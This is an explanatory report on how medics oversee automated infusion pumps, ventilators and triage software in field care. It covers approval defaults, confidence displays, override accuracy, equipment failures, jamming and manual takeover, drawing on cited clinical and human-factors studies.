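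A semi-automatic defibrillator waits for someone to press a button, which delays the shock. *In-Field Comparison between Fully Automatic and Semi-Automatic Defibrillators* compared emergency crews in neighboring communities. Once the pads were in place, the fully automatic devices delivered a shock in an average of 16.6 seconds and the semi-automatic ones in 44.3. Survival to hospital discharge was 26 percent with the fully automatic devices and zero with the semi-automatic ones. The 28-second delay is unlikely to explain all of that gap, and the researchers didn't assign the devices at random. The semi-automatic devices were better at detecting the rhythm that needs a shock.

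Most defibrillator errors are missed shocks. *Performance and error analysis of automated external defibrillator use* counted 132 errors in use outside hospitals. In 130 of them, a patient who needed a shock didn't get one, and the other two were inappropriate shocks. Operators were responsible for 70 of the missed shocks and devices for 55. Some operator errors don't involve the shock button, so a fully automatic device wouldn't have prevented all 70.

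The main argument for requiring a button press is that a shock could injure someone touching the patient. *Safety of fully automatic external defibrillation* (Hosmans, Maquoi and colleagues, 2008) tested this by having untrained members of the public use a defibrillator on a manikin while a bystander touched its arm. In the 150 analyzable cases, both rescuer and bystander were clear of the manikin in 34 percent of shocks from the automatic device, but only 18 percent from the semi-automatic one. Hosmans and colleagues suggest that the automatic device gave more instructions, and that people using the semi-automatic one paid less attention to the bystander.

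So a required button press did not make people check. If A's pump requires approval, the prompt should be about something the medic can see, such as whether the needle is still in the vein. But the case for acting by default is unusually strong for defibrillators, because a heart in a shockable rhythm can't wait, while a few minutes at the old rate may do A no harm. A's pump also makes hundreds of decisions and bases them on a less reliable signal.

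### Countdowns and limited changes

A designer can combine the defaults in a veto countdown. A's screen might show that the rate will rise from 60 to 120 milliliters a minute in 30 seconds unless someone stops it. In the model, that delay does 0.25 units of harm, so the countdown is worthwhile only if it raises the share of errors the medic catches by at least 12.5 percentage points, from 30 to 42.5 percent. A one-minute countdown would have to raise it to 55 percent. If an error would do 400 units of harm, however, a one-minute countdown would need to raise the share by only 2.5 points.

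Countdowns therefore suit large, risky changes. A countdown before every adjustment would sound once a minute, and the medic would soon stop listening. The designer also has to decide how a new reading affects the timer. If A's pump gets a reading every 60 seconds and each one restarts a 90-second countdown, the pump will never switch to the new rate.

Another design lets the pump make small changes automatically but requires approval for large ones. Suppose the medic has approved 60 milliliters a minute and allows automatic changes of up to 20 either way. If the controller calculates 120, the pump goes to 80 at once and requests approval for the rest. A gets some of the extra fluid even if nobody responds. The pump must measure the 20 from the rate the medic last approved. If it measured from the latest rate instead, five steps of 20 would raise the rate from 60 to 160 without approval.

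Ventilator makers automate some settings and leave others to staff. AFRL's researchers are working on automatic control of oxygen and the volume of gas breathed each minute, but only on advice for positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), which keeps the lungs from emptying fully between breaths. The ventilator in ACTiVE adjusted PEEP automatically in patients with severe lung inflammation, but staff set it for patients with brain injuries or long-standing high carbon dioxide. Clinicians could override the ventilator's presets at any time. This division fits the model, because a wrong oxygen setting is easy to reverse, while too much PEEP can be dangerous for a bleeding casualty.

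It isn't always clear from a system's description whether it only suggests changes or also makes them. AFRL's *Interoperable Medical Platform for Autonomous Care Technologies* (2025) describes software that would read data from several devices and "suggest setting changes" to ventilators and pumps, but it also mentions autonomous control. A medic using such a platform would need to know, for each setting, whether a suggested change takes effect automatically.

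### Defaults that change with the number of casualties

A system could also change its default as the medic gets busier. Suppose approval takes half a minute for each casualty in the medic's care. With two casualties, A waits one minute, and approval is still slightly better in the original model. With three, A waits a minute and a half, and acting is better. For the large increase in norepinephrine, the system would switch only with more than 24 casualties, so using a single threshold for every treatment would be a mistake.

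The number of casualties is only a rough guide to how busy the medic is, because three people with broken wrists need less attention than one who can't breathe. The device could instead measure how long the medic took to answer its last few requests, but a slow answer may mean the medic was examining a casualty carefully.

A worse problem with shifting defaults is that they change what the medic's silence means. Suppose a medic with two casualties sees a recommendation to double A's fluid, suspects a loose sensor, and ignores the recommendation, planning to check the sensor in a minute. Then C arrives and someone connects C to the system. With three casualties, the pump acts unless vetoed, so it doubles A's fluid, even though the medic believes that ignoring the recommendation was enough to refuse it.

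The opposite shift can be as dangerous. If C leaves on a vehicle and the count drops to two, A's pump starts waiting for approval again. A medic used to automatic adjustment may walk away and leave A at a fixed rate while the bleeding gets worse. A lost signal from C's arm sensor could have the same effect if the software counts sensors instead of people.

FDA's advice to announce changes of mode would help, but a busy medic could miss one more announcement. In a safer design, the system would propose the change and the medic would make it with one tap. The change would apply to A's pump until the medic reversed it. Any recommendation already on the screen should keep the default it started with. The screen should also show what will happen if nobody responds, for example "stays at 60" or "rises to 120 in 30 seconds", so the medic doesn't have to remember which mode the pump is in.

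A medical director could set a rule for each treatment in advance, in case the medic is too busy even for that tap. The devices could always adjust B's oxygen on their own, and A's fluid within a limit. A large increase in norepinephrine could always require an answer. These fixed rules would sometimes produce the worse default for the moment, but medics could learn them before deployment. To find out whether a shifting default is worth the confusion, researchers would need to give medics both fixed and shifting defaults in a simulation, add and remove casualties without warning, and ask the medics at intervals what each device will do next.

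## Does showing the system's confidence improve overrides?

If casualty C's software showed its confidence in each triage category, the medic could save overrides for the doubtful ones. Many clinicians want this from the programs they already use. A radiologist complains in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* that "the software will never say that it doesn't know". A good display would help the medic correct more wrong recommendations without overturning more right ones. In a trial where both can be counted, showing confidence led pharmacists to correct more wrong recommendations but not to overturn more right ones.

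### What "80 percent" could mean

Suppose the screen shows "Delayed: 80%" for C. The number could be the chance that C isn't bleeding, or the chance that "delayed" is the right category. These two probabilities can differ widely. Even a 20 percent chance of internal bleeding may make "immediate" the right category, because untreated bleeding can kill. The software could then be almost certain that "immediate" is right while estimating only a 20 percent chance of bleeding.

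The number could also describe the sensor signal, for example that 80 percent of the last minute's readings were usable. It could instead show how closely C resembles the patients in the training data. Even with a perfect signal, the software may give poor advice about a casualty with severe hypothermia if its developers trained it on warm patients.

The medic would have reason to examine C's belly if bleeding was possible, to reseat the sensor if the signal was weak, and to rely on their own examination if C was an unfamiliar kind of patient. If the software averaged a signal score of 95 with a familiarity score of 45, it would display 70. The medic might then spend a minute reseating a sensor that was working well.

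*Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* makes a similar distinction for software that drafts treatment guidelines. It recommends reporting the certainty of the medical evidence separately from the model's confidence in its reading of that evidence, because one can be high when the other is low.

A confidence percentage doesn't make sense for some triage choices. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that people can match their trust to a system's reliability only if there is some way to judge whether its output is correct. Software can't estimate the chance that treating an injured attacker before a victim is "right" unless somebody has already decided what triage should achieve.

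### When 80 percent should mean 80 in 100

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the software gives each of 100 casualties an 80 percent chance of needing a lifesaving intervention, about 80 of them should need one. If only 60 do, the software is overconfident.

Developers often report how well a model ranks patients, which doesn't show whether its probabilities are accurate. *Advancements in smart healthcare in emergency trauma care* describes a model that used the first 15 minutes of care to predict who would receive a lifesaving intervention. The model's area under the curve was 0.81, which means that, given one patient who received an intervention and one who didn't, it would rank the first higher about 81 percent of the time. If the developers halved every probability, the ranking and the score would stay the same, but an 80 percent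 risk would appear as 40 percent.

Calibration can fail when a unit uses the software on casualties who differ from the patients in the training data. Suppose half of the training patients needed an intervention, but only one in ten of the unit's casualties does. Among the training patients, vital signs that produced an 80 percent reading raised the odds of needing the intervention fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1. If those signs are equally informative in the field, they raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, so about 31 of every 100 casualties with an 80 percent reading would need the intervention. The error could be larger if cold, exertion or painkillers change what the vital signs indicate.

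High confidence does not protect against this. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* tested software that classified images of the digestive tract. On images like those it had learned from, the most confident quarter of its answers were all correct. When the image resolution changed, 85 percent of the most confident quarter were correct, and the software found only 61 percent of the abnormalities in that quarter. C's software needs a separate check for unfamiliar patients because its confidence figure may be wrong for them.

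Medics might learn to correct for a badly calibrated display. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people used an AI's stated confidence to predict whether it was right. Over 50 trials, they got better at allowing for consistent overconfidence or underconfidence. Many struggled when the researchers reversed the scale so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Medics would need similar practice on cases with known answers, because a medic who evacuates a casualty by helicopter may never hear whether the casualty was bleeding.

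### Comparing the medic's chance with the software's

In principle, the medic should override when their own chance of being right exceeds the software's. Suppose C must be either "immediate" or "delayed". The software recommends "delayed" and is right 80 percent of the time at that confidence. The medic thinks "immediate" but is right about 70 percent of similar casualties. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that the medic is the one who is right is:

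(0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 37 percent

The medic should therefore accept "delayed". Suppose instead that the medic finds that C's belly is hard and swollen, and is right 90 percent of the time about casualties with that sign. The same calculation gives a 69 percent chance that the medic is right, so the medic should override.

The rule treats both mistakes as equally harmful. If missing a bleed did five times as much harm as treating C too early, the medic should choose "immediate" even at 37 percent. The calculation also depends on the medic and the system making mistakes independently, but in the skin-disease study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians and the program tended to fail on the same questions.

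A calibrated display shows the medic how likely the software is to be right. To decide whether to override it, the medic also has to weigh their own accuracy, which people judge poorly. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), the researchers told participants that the AI had been correct about 76 percent of the time. Participants were correct 37 percent of the time by themselves and 50 percent after seeing the AI's answers. Someone who knew both the AI's accuracy and their own would have accepted nearly all of its answers.

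Clinicians can make the same mistake. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists switched to the AI's answer only 10 percent of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 86 percent of the time when they were right and it was wrong. They resisted bad advice mainly because they resisted most of the AI's advice, including when it was correct.

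Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, estimated the person's accuracy as well as the AI's. They collected a person's decisions on a few cases, worked out the rules that person seemed to use, let the person correct those rules, and then estimated how often the rules would give the right answer in cases like the current one. In their experiment, 293 online participants guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Designs that used both the person's and the AI's estimated accuracy led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone. A unit could build similar profiles from medics' training cases, but a profile based on a rested medic's decisions in a classroom may overestimate that medic's accuracy at four in the morning.

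### Percentages and the pharmacist trial

A percentage lets the medic make this comparison directly, but people may react only to low numbers. In the breast cancer study *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), participants agreed with the AI less and took longer when it showed low confidence. High confidence didn't significantly increase agreement, and it slightly lowered diagnostic performance.

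*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) gives enough detail to count both kinds of override error. Thirty pharmacists compared photographs of filled pill bottles with reference images and accepted or rejected each bottle. Each pharmacist made 100 decisions without AI and 100 with it. Half saw only whether the pills' features matched, while the other half also saw a graph of the AI's predicted probabilities. The figures below combine the results for each kind of advice.

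| Result with AI | No confidence shown | Confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| Missed overrides, as a share of wrong advice | 19% | 14% |
| Wrongful overrides, as a share of right advice | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| Wrongly filled bottles accepted, out of 24 | 2.3 | 1.2 |

Showing the system's confidence made pharmacists more suspicious of both good and bad advice. Since most of the advice was good, they made slightly more errors overall. But they accepted about half as many wrong pills, and rechecking a correct bottle does little harm. They were also 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster on average than pharmacists who weren't shown the system's confidence, depending on the kind of advice.

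A more accurate AI would change the balance between missed and wrongful overrides. The researchers chose images that lowered the AI's accuracy from 98 to 79 percent so that pharmacists would see enough errors. If pharmacists behaved the same way with the 98 percent version, the graph would prevent about one missed override and cause about 25 wrongful ones in every 1,000 decisions. For casualty C, a wrongful override could send someone else to the back of the evacuation queue. The trial was small, and each pharmacist saw only two bottles that the AI wrongly approved.

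### Colors, ranges, words and warnings

Three colored levels are quicker to read than a graph, but the middle one can be hard to act on. When Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed emergency physicians about their trauma display, one said it would be unclear whether "medium risk" meant the system recommended treatment. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports that people took 2.32 seconds to respond to medium-risk warnings about online payments, compared with about 2.15 seconds for low- or high-risk warnings.

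Green can also reassure people too much. Two of the six people who saw traffic-light colors in interviews for *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* raised this concern. If 5 percent of casualties with a green reading are bleeding, the medic still needs to recheck everyone with that reading. Clinicians and families in *Identification of Requirements for a Postoperative Pediatric Pain Risk Communication Tool* pointed out that color-blind users may misread the colors. Some clinicians, however, thought red would get their attention.

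A range such as "risk of bleeding 10 to 70 percent" shows uncertainty that "40 percent" leaves out, but it doesn't tell the medic what to do. For triage categories, the equivalent is a set of possible answers, such as "immediate or delayed", from which the medic still has to choose. One technique, conformal prediction, builds these sets so that they contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent, provided new cases resemble the ones used to set it up. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that a set may convey better than a single answer that several labels fit the evidence, but finds that the best way for a person to use one is not well defined.

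Showing uncertainty in forecasts made users of a nurse-scheduling tool less confident in their decisions, according to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026). Adding the forecasts' past performance didn't significantly restore that confidence. Lower confidence would be useful when people are wrong, but participants' confidence was not significantly related to how well they did the task.

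A phrase such as "probably bleeding" is easy to read and to repeat over a radio. But one medic may take "probably" to mean 55 percent and another 90, so a unit would need to agree on a few terms and practice with them.

The screen could instead show a warning only when confidence is low. This fits the breast cancer results, where only low confidence made people more careful. It would also help with cases that are hard for both the medic and the software. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors whom the AI misled tended to be less sure of those cases, and the AI's output was often unstable. The researchers suggest showing the AI's uncertainty but didn't test it. But the medic may take the lack of a warning as a guarantee that the software is right, even when it is overconfident about an unfamiliar casualty.

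Other cues have made people check less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of marking uncertainty in a language model's answers. Marking individual words or word fragments in the text increased agreement with the AI but did not make people better at finding its errors. Marking uncertain relations between pieces of information led people to follow fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

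Greater trust is weak evidence that showing a system's confidence improves overrides. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased tissue on scans. When the AI's uncertainty was shown, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. Those results don't show whether the physicians caught more of the AI's mistakes.

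### Withholding the recommendation

Software could also withhold its recommendation when it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 hospital clinicians. Each worked through nine written cases of respiratory failure, three without AI and six with it. For each patient, they decided separately whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few right ones. The table covers only the decisions where the AI's prediction was marked for withholding.

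| Condition | Correct decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the predictions were withheld, clinicians no longer gave more unneeded treatment than they did without AI, but they still failed to give needed treatment more often than they did without AI. They may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. That mistake could be fatal for C. A screen that reads "Bleeding not assessed: examine C" would be safer than a blank space.

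Experience with decision-support software might help clinicians cope when an AI withholds predictions. When the AI did so, the rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such software at work, compared with 2 points among those who had. But this comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were older and more often physicians. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, which no device in the field could do.

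Withholding the system's less confident answers also gives the medic more work. In the digestive-tract study, keeping only the most confident quarter of answers after the resolution change would have sent the other three-quarters, including most of the abnormal images, to an expert. A medic with three casualties may be unable to handle all the hardest decisions at once.

### Confidence under time pressure

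People in a hurry may make less use of any of these displays. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology decisions, participants' average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. A medic under similar pressure might notice the category and skip the percentage beside it.

The timed trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues showed clinicians a risk prediction together with a recommendation. The odds of a correct decision on borderline questions were 2.23 times as high as without AI. Nobody saw the recommendation without the risk prediction, so the experiment can't show whether the prediction added anything. Many participants had answered before either appeared, so a confidence figure for C would have to be on the screen before the medic commits to a category.

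Medics can learn a system's overall reliability before they deploy, when they have time to think about it. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2008 defense study of a device that helped people tell friend from foe in combat. People who knew its reliability trusted it and relied on it more than people who didn't. An overall figure can't show which casualty the software is wrong about, but it gives the medic a starting point for the comparison.

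### What a pump can show instead

Casualty A's pump changes its rate every minute, so a confidence percentage beside each rate would be of little use. The medic needs to know whether the controller can still do its job, and three cues help with that.

When the signal is poor, the controller may be working from a bad reading. The screen should show the last good reading and its age, for example "58 mmHg, 4 minutes ago". The medic can reseat the cuff or feel for a pulse. This cue won't help detect a reading that is steady but wrong.

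The second cue is that the pump's output has reached its limit, which FDA already recommends showing. If the pressure signal is good, the medic should look for worsening bleeding or a kinked line. If the signal is poor, the medic should check the pressure before adding fluid, because a false low reading may have driven the pump to its limit.

The third cue is that the pressure is rising more slowly than predicted, even though the pump has capacity left. The supervisory software that Snider and colleagues tested treated this as a sign of hidden bleeding and sped up the pump, but a displaced needle would also slow the rise. If the screen showed the cue instead, the medic could check the needle in a few seconds, and then the wound, before the pump reached its limit.

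In the experiments above, clinicians judged advice, so the results don't show whether these cues would lead medics to stop a pump at the right moments.

### Reading the screen in one or two seconds

Pharmacists sitting at a computer in a quiet room took about 5 to 8 seconds on average to decide, even with the probability graph. A medic who looks up from C's airway may have one or two seconds. In that time, the medic can probably take in one short message and the action it calls for, such as "A: CHECK NEEDLE". Even for a hospital trauma room, the physicians whom Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed wanted a concise display that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time.

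None of these experiments tested gloves, darkness or battlefield noise, so the design choices here rest on practical reasoning. A medic wearing bloody gloves shouldn't have to tap a small icon to find out why confidence is low. Red and white look similar under a red lamp, so each warning also needs its own word, shape or position on the screen. A bright display could reveal the medic's location. Gunfire or a helicopter can drown out a spoken alert. A vibrating phone or wristband could replace it, provided the medic only has to remember that a vibration means to look at the screen immediately.

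## Can a medic take over when the device fails, loses power or is jammed?

Casualty A's pump will sometimes fail, however clear its screen is, and someone will have to do its work. Every arrangement of authority relies on someone being able to take over. A remote physician can make the final decision only if someone beside A can carry it out, and a medic who delegates A's care to the pump needs it to stay safe until somebody returns. How much work the medic must take over depends on what has failed.

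| Failure | What stops | What still works |
|---|---|---|
| Lost sensor | Automatic adjustment of that treatment | The pump or ventilator, at a fixed setting |
| Stopped pump or blocked line | Delivery of the fluid or drug | Monitoring, alarms and the radio |
| Flat battery | Everything on that battery, perhaps including the alarm | Other devices and anything worked by hand |
| Software fault | Automatic control, the display or both | The motor, perhaps at its last rate |
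| Cyberattack | Whatever the attacker controls, and readings may be false | Equipment with no network connection |
| Jammed radio link | The remote physician, remote control and networked advice | Controllers and software that run on the spot |

A frozen program can be much harder to detect than a failing battery, which usually gives a warning, because the screen may still show a normal pressure while the pump keeps running. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026) review automatic controllers for blood pressure drugs in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*. They recommend a watchdog, a separate check that the controller is still sending a regular signal, and describe communication faults that delayed or blocked dose changes. Staff had to interrupt one early controller in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering and other movement spoiled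 the cuff readings, and wounded soldiers often get cold and shiver too.

### How often equipment fails on the move

No failure rates for automatic pumps or ventilators in field care appear to be public. The closest figures come from moving critically ill patients within and between hospitals. *Transferring the critically ill patient* puts the rate of technical incidents, including power and gas supply failures, at 9 to 36 percent. *Adverse events during intrahospital transport of critically ill patients* recorded equipment incidents in 86 transports, or 32.8 percent. In 52 of these the patient was unaffected, so equipment problems affected the patient in about 13 percent of all transports.

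The most relevant figure for casualty B is in *Recommendations for the intra-hospital transport of critically ill patients*, which cites a study where portable ventilators had problems in about 22 percent of transports. A third of these problems were gas or electrical failures, which is roughly 7 in every 100 transports. Another third were only untimely alarms.

Crews may get better at preventing faults. *Inter-hospital transport of critically ill patients; expect surprises* describes a mobile intensive care service that logged 55 technical problems while moving 353 patients. Most of the problems happened in the service's early period.

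The log included faults that staff found in daily checks, and few had much effect on patients. A field unit with new equipment would be starting that learning in worse conditions. A spare pump wouldn't solve every problem either. *Nursing interventions to ensure the safety of critically ill patients* describes a study in which 62.7 percent of incidents involved a drip coming out of the vein.

### The time budget for a takeover

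To take over safely, the medic has to notice the failure, understand it, reach the casualty and act, all before the casualty comes to harm.

Suppose A's pump is giving 20 milliliters of fluid a minute to hold blood pressure at 65 mmHg, and every 100 milliliters raises the pressure by about 5 mmHg. If the pump stops, the pressure falls by about 1 mmHg a minute. If A is in danger at 50 mmHg, the medic has about 15 minutes to take over.

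B is too heavily sedated to breathe without the ventilator. If B's injured lungs hold 600 milliliters of usable oxygen and B's body uses 300 a minute, the oxygen will last two minutes after the ventilator stops. In both cases, the medic needs three minutes to finish with casualty C's airway.

| Step | A's pump stops | B's ventilator stops |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Understanding | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
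| Reaching the casualty | 180 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Acting | 90 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total | 6 minutes | 3 minutes 50 seconds |
| Time the casualty can tolerate | 15 minutes | 2 minutes |

The medic can restore B's treatment sooner than A's but still too late to save B. A better alarm wouldn't change this, because even if the medic noticed and understood the failure instantly, reaching B and squeezing the bag would take 200 seconds. A soldier sitting beside B with a bag could save B. If that soldier needs 10 seconds to reach B, the total time to restore treatment drops to one minute.

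If only the automatic oxygen control fails, the ventilator keeps giving breaths and the medic has much longer.

### How long clinicians take

Hospital staff can restart a pump quickly when they are close to it. Waterson and Bedner (2019), in *Types and Frequency of Infusion Pump Alarms and Infusion-Interruption to Infusion-Recovery Times*, studied the logs of 1,183 European hospital pumps. For norepinephrine and three similar drugs, the median time from alarm to restart was between 7.5 and 17.5 seconds, depending on the type of intensive care unit. The paper's table gives a maximum restart time of 444 seconds, although its text mentions delays of more than 13 minutes. Both authors worked for the pumps' manufacturer.

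Long delays matter with these drugs because the body clears them fast. Waterson and Bedner put the half-life of norepinephrine in the blood at two to three minutes. If A's norepinephrine stopped for eight minutes, 6 to 16 percent of the original level would remain.

Eight minutes is a realistic delay for someone with several patients. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, 16 nurses each cared for five simulated patients and took a median of 8.12 minutes to respond to important alarms. They responded much faster with a wearable aid that helped them sort alarms. The pumps in Waterson and Bedner's study would have made sorting difficult, because a blocked antibiotic line set off the same alarm as a blocked norepinephrine line.

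Some faults also take time to trigger an alarm. Felippe and colleagues recommend alerting the clinician when two consecutive cuff readings are missing. With one reading a minute, A's cuff could be off for two minutes before the medic hears an alarm.

A broken machine can distract people from the patient. Biot, Sanoussi and Marechal (2024), in *Assessment of the Impact of Technical Incidents in Critical Situations*, gave ten hospital teams a simulated infant on a ventilator with a blocked breathing tube. For five of the teams, they also disconnected the ventilator's oxygen supply. Those teams took a median of 223 seconds to remove the blocked tube, compared with 94 seconds for the others. They worked on the oxygen connection and tried to ventilate the infant by hand through the blocked tube, which did not help. An instructor stepped in after five minutes, so the slowest teams might have taken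 longer without help.

The size of the delay is uncertain because there were only ten sessions and the teams included first- or second-year residents. But a medic could easily make the same mistake with B. After disconnecting the ventilator and squeezing the bag, the medic should check that B's chest rises. If it doesn't, the problem may be in the tube or the chest, and repairing the ventilator can wait.

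There is little comparable evidence for closed-loop controllers. Felippe and colleagues found that studies often describe takeover delays without measuring them. One exception is the ReFit transport tests, in which a loose cable interrupted automatic control for about 25 minutes. The FDA recommends that manufacturers running clinical studies collect data on how users respond when a fault occurs and the device enters fallback. Such data would show which step in the time budget takes too long.

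### When a steady pressure hides bleeding

The hidden deterioration that FDA warns about can also leave a medic less time to take over. *Automated closed-loop resuscitation of multiple hemorrhages* (Marques, Ford and colleagues, 2017) compared, in sheep, controllers meant to hold blood pressure at a target through repeated bleeds. This keeps blood flowing to the organs, but it makes blood pressure a poor guide to how badly the casualty is bleeding.

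In this invented example, A's bleeding gets worse over half an hour. The pump keeps each rate until the next row.

| Minute | Pressure | Pump rate per minute | Total fluid given | Heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 mmHg | 20 mL | 500 mL | 105 |
| 10 | 65 mmHg | 40 mL | 700 mL | 112 |
| 20 | 64 mmHg | 80 mL | 1,100 mL | 121 |
| 30 | 64 mmHg | 120 mL | 1,900 mL | 133 |

A needed 200 milliliters in the first ten minutes and 800 in the last ten, but a medic who looks only at the pressure would think A was stable. If the pump stops at minute 30, A no longer gets the 120 milliliters a minute it was supplying. By the same rough rule, the pressure would fall by 6 mmHg a minute and reach 50 in a little over two minutes, compared with 15 minutes if the pump had stopped at minute 0. The medic's six-minute takeover, fast enough at the start, would now be too slow.

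The real fall could be faster or slower, because the body tries to compensate for blood loss and the effect of each dose changes. Even so, A's fluid pump can become as urgent as B's ventilator while the pressure hardly changes. *A Lumped-Parameter Model of the Cardiovascular System Response* notes the concern that closed-loop devices may give caregivers a false sense of security, and this is one way that could happen.

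The medic therefore needs to see how the pump rate, the total fluid and the heart rate have changed, next to the pressure. Another useful trend is how much the pressure rises for a given volume, which the adaptive controller that Rodgers and colleagues tested already tracks. If that rise shrinks, the medic should check the needle and the wound.

The pump could also combine these figures into an estimate such as "if pump stops: about 2 minutes". The medic would then know to stay close to A, or to leave someone else there, before anything failed. Developers would have to test the estimate carefully, since a medic might walk away if it were too long.

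B's oxygen needs the same kind of display. A saturation of 94 percent is reassuring if B is breathing 40 percent oxygen, but much less so if the ventilator has had to raise the oxygen to 80 percent.

### What jamming cuts off

Jamming drowns out a radio signal with interference. Russian electronic warfare units have attacked Ukrainian military communications, according to The War Zone's *Russia’s Electronic Warfare Capabilities Have Had Mixed Results Against Ukraine*. An analyst named Muzyka told Coffee or Die, a military magazine, that every Russian combined-arms brigade has a company able to jam communications in an area of up to 50 kilometers.

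An army can also lose its radio links through its own actions. New America's *The Future of War is Electromagnetic* reports that Russian jammers interfered with Russian army communications. It also describes Ukrainian forces locating and attacking Russian troops who used unsecured phones. A medic might therefore have to switch off a working link to avoid revealing where the casualties are. RUSI's *Russian Comms in Ukraine* also judged that some commercial radios carried by Russian troops would be relatively easy to jam.

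These accounts are about combat communications in general. There appears to be no public study of how many medical consultations were lost to jamming in Ukraine, or of what happened to the patients.

If jamming cuts the link to A's physician, a controller running on the pump can keep treating A, but only if it gets its readings by wire. If the cuff sends them by Bluetooth, a jammer that covers that frequency could stop automatic control too. Jamming could also stop casualty C's triage software if it depends on a wireless sensor, even if the software runs on the medic's phone.

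Losing contact with the remote physician matters most when the medic needs help with something unfamiliar, and a pump that works without a radio can't replace that help. In the randomized trial *Telemedicine Improves Performance of a Two-Incision Lower Leg Fasciotomy by Combat Medics*, special operations medics performed an operation to relieve pressure in the leg better with remote help.

When the link fails, the pump should keep the last target it confirmed and show that the physician can no longer change it. The link's return can also be dangerous. Suppose the physician orders a target of 80 just as the jamming starts, and the order arrives 20 minutes later, after the medic has found that A's wound is bleeding again. Each remote order needs a time stamp and an expiry time so that the pump can reject the expired order, and the physician then has to send it again.

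### When the readings are false

A cyberattack can be harder to deal with than jamming, because the equipment may seem to work. *Behavioral responses to a cyber attack in a hospital environment* describes a simulation in which each participant cared for three patients while an attacker took over their monitors one at a time. The monitors showed critically low blood pressure, which contradicted what the patients expressed.

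B is sedated and can't contradict the monitor. If A's pump received a falsely low blood pressure reading, it would give more fluid without detecting a fault or entering fallback mode. The medic would have to feel A's pulse, check the pressure with a separate cuff and disconnect the pump from the suspect readings. Turning off the network might not be enough if the attacker had already changed the software.

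Attackers might get into automated care systems through phones. The War Zone reports that a Russian electronic warfare system may have put malware into the Android-based software that Ukrainian artillery used to aim its guns. Cole, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Readying Military Medicine for AI-Enabled Warfare*, list cybersecurity among the weaknesses of military medicine and recommend adding AI scenarios to simulation exercises. In one such scenario, trainers could give medics a false reading and time how long they take to check it by hand.

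### Stop, hold or use a preset rate

If A's pump loses its pressure reading but still has power, it can stop, hold its last rate or switch to a preset rate, depending on how its designer programmed it. Suppose the reading disappears at minute 30 of the bleeding example, when the medic is ten minutes away. Before the medic arrives, A would receive nothing if the pump stops, 1,200 milliliters if it holds its last rate, and 200 milliliters if it switches to a preset rate of 20 milliliters a minute.

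If A really is bleeding that fast, holding the rate is the best of the three. But perhaps the cuff was slipping before it failed and false low readings drove the rate up to 120, in which case holding would continue the error. A safer version would use the average rate from the last few minutes of good signal and keep counting toward the pump's total limit.

Holding the pump at its last rate is different from letting the controller keep using the last reading. If a low reading froze, a PID controller would keep accumulating error, known as windup, and speed up the pump. Felippe and colleagues accept using the last reading for very short gaps but call it hazardous during a long loss of signal.

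Stopping makes sense if A was at the target pressure and needed almost no fluid, and it avoids giving too much. But Snider and colleagues consider overshooting the target much less of a concern in trauma resuscitation. That favors continuing for a few minutes over stopping at once, at least while A is bleeding.

A preset rate is most useful when nobody can trust the recent readings, or when the medic will be away for a long time. The medic could choose it based on A's wound when starting the pump, whereas a rate chosen at the factory would have to suit both a casualty who has stopped bleeding and one who hasn't. The pump could hold the recent average for five minutes before switching to the preset rate.

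Other treatments need different choices. Norepinephrine should continue at its last reliable dose. If B's finger sensor falls off, the ventilator should keep giving breaths and hold the oxygen level or raise it moderately. Too much oxygen for half an hour is usually less dangerous than too little, though it empties the cylinder faster.

None of these choices is available once the battery is flat.

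### What the medic can do by hand

If B's ventilator fails, somebody has to squeeze the bag once every six seconds, or 600 times an hour. The medic can show another soldier how to do this and then return to A, as long as someone keeps checking that B's chest rises.

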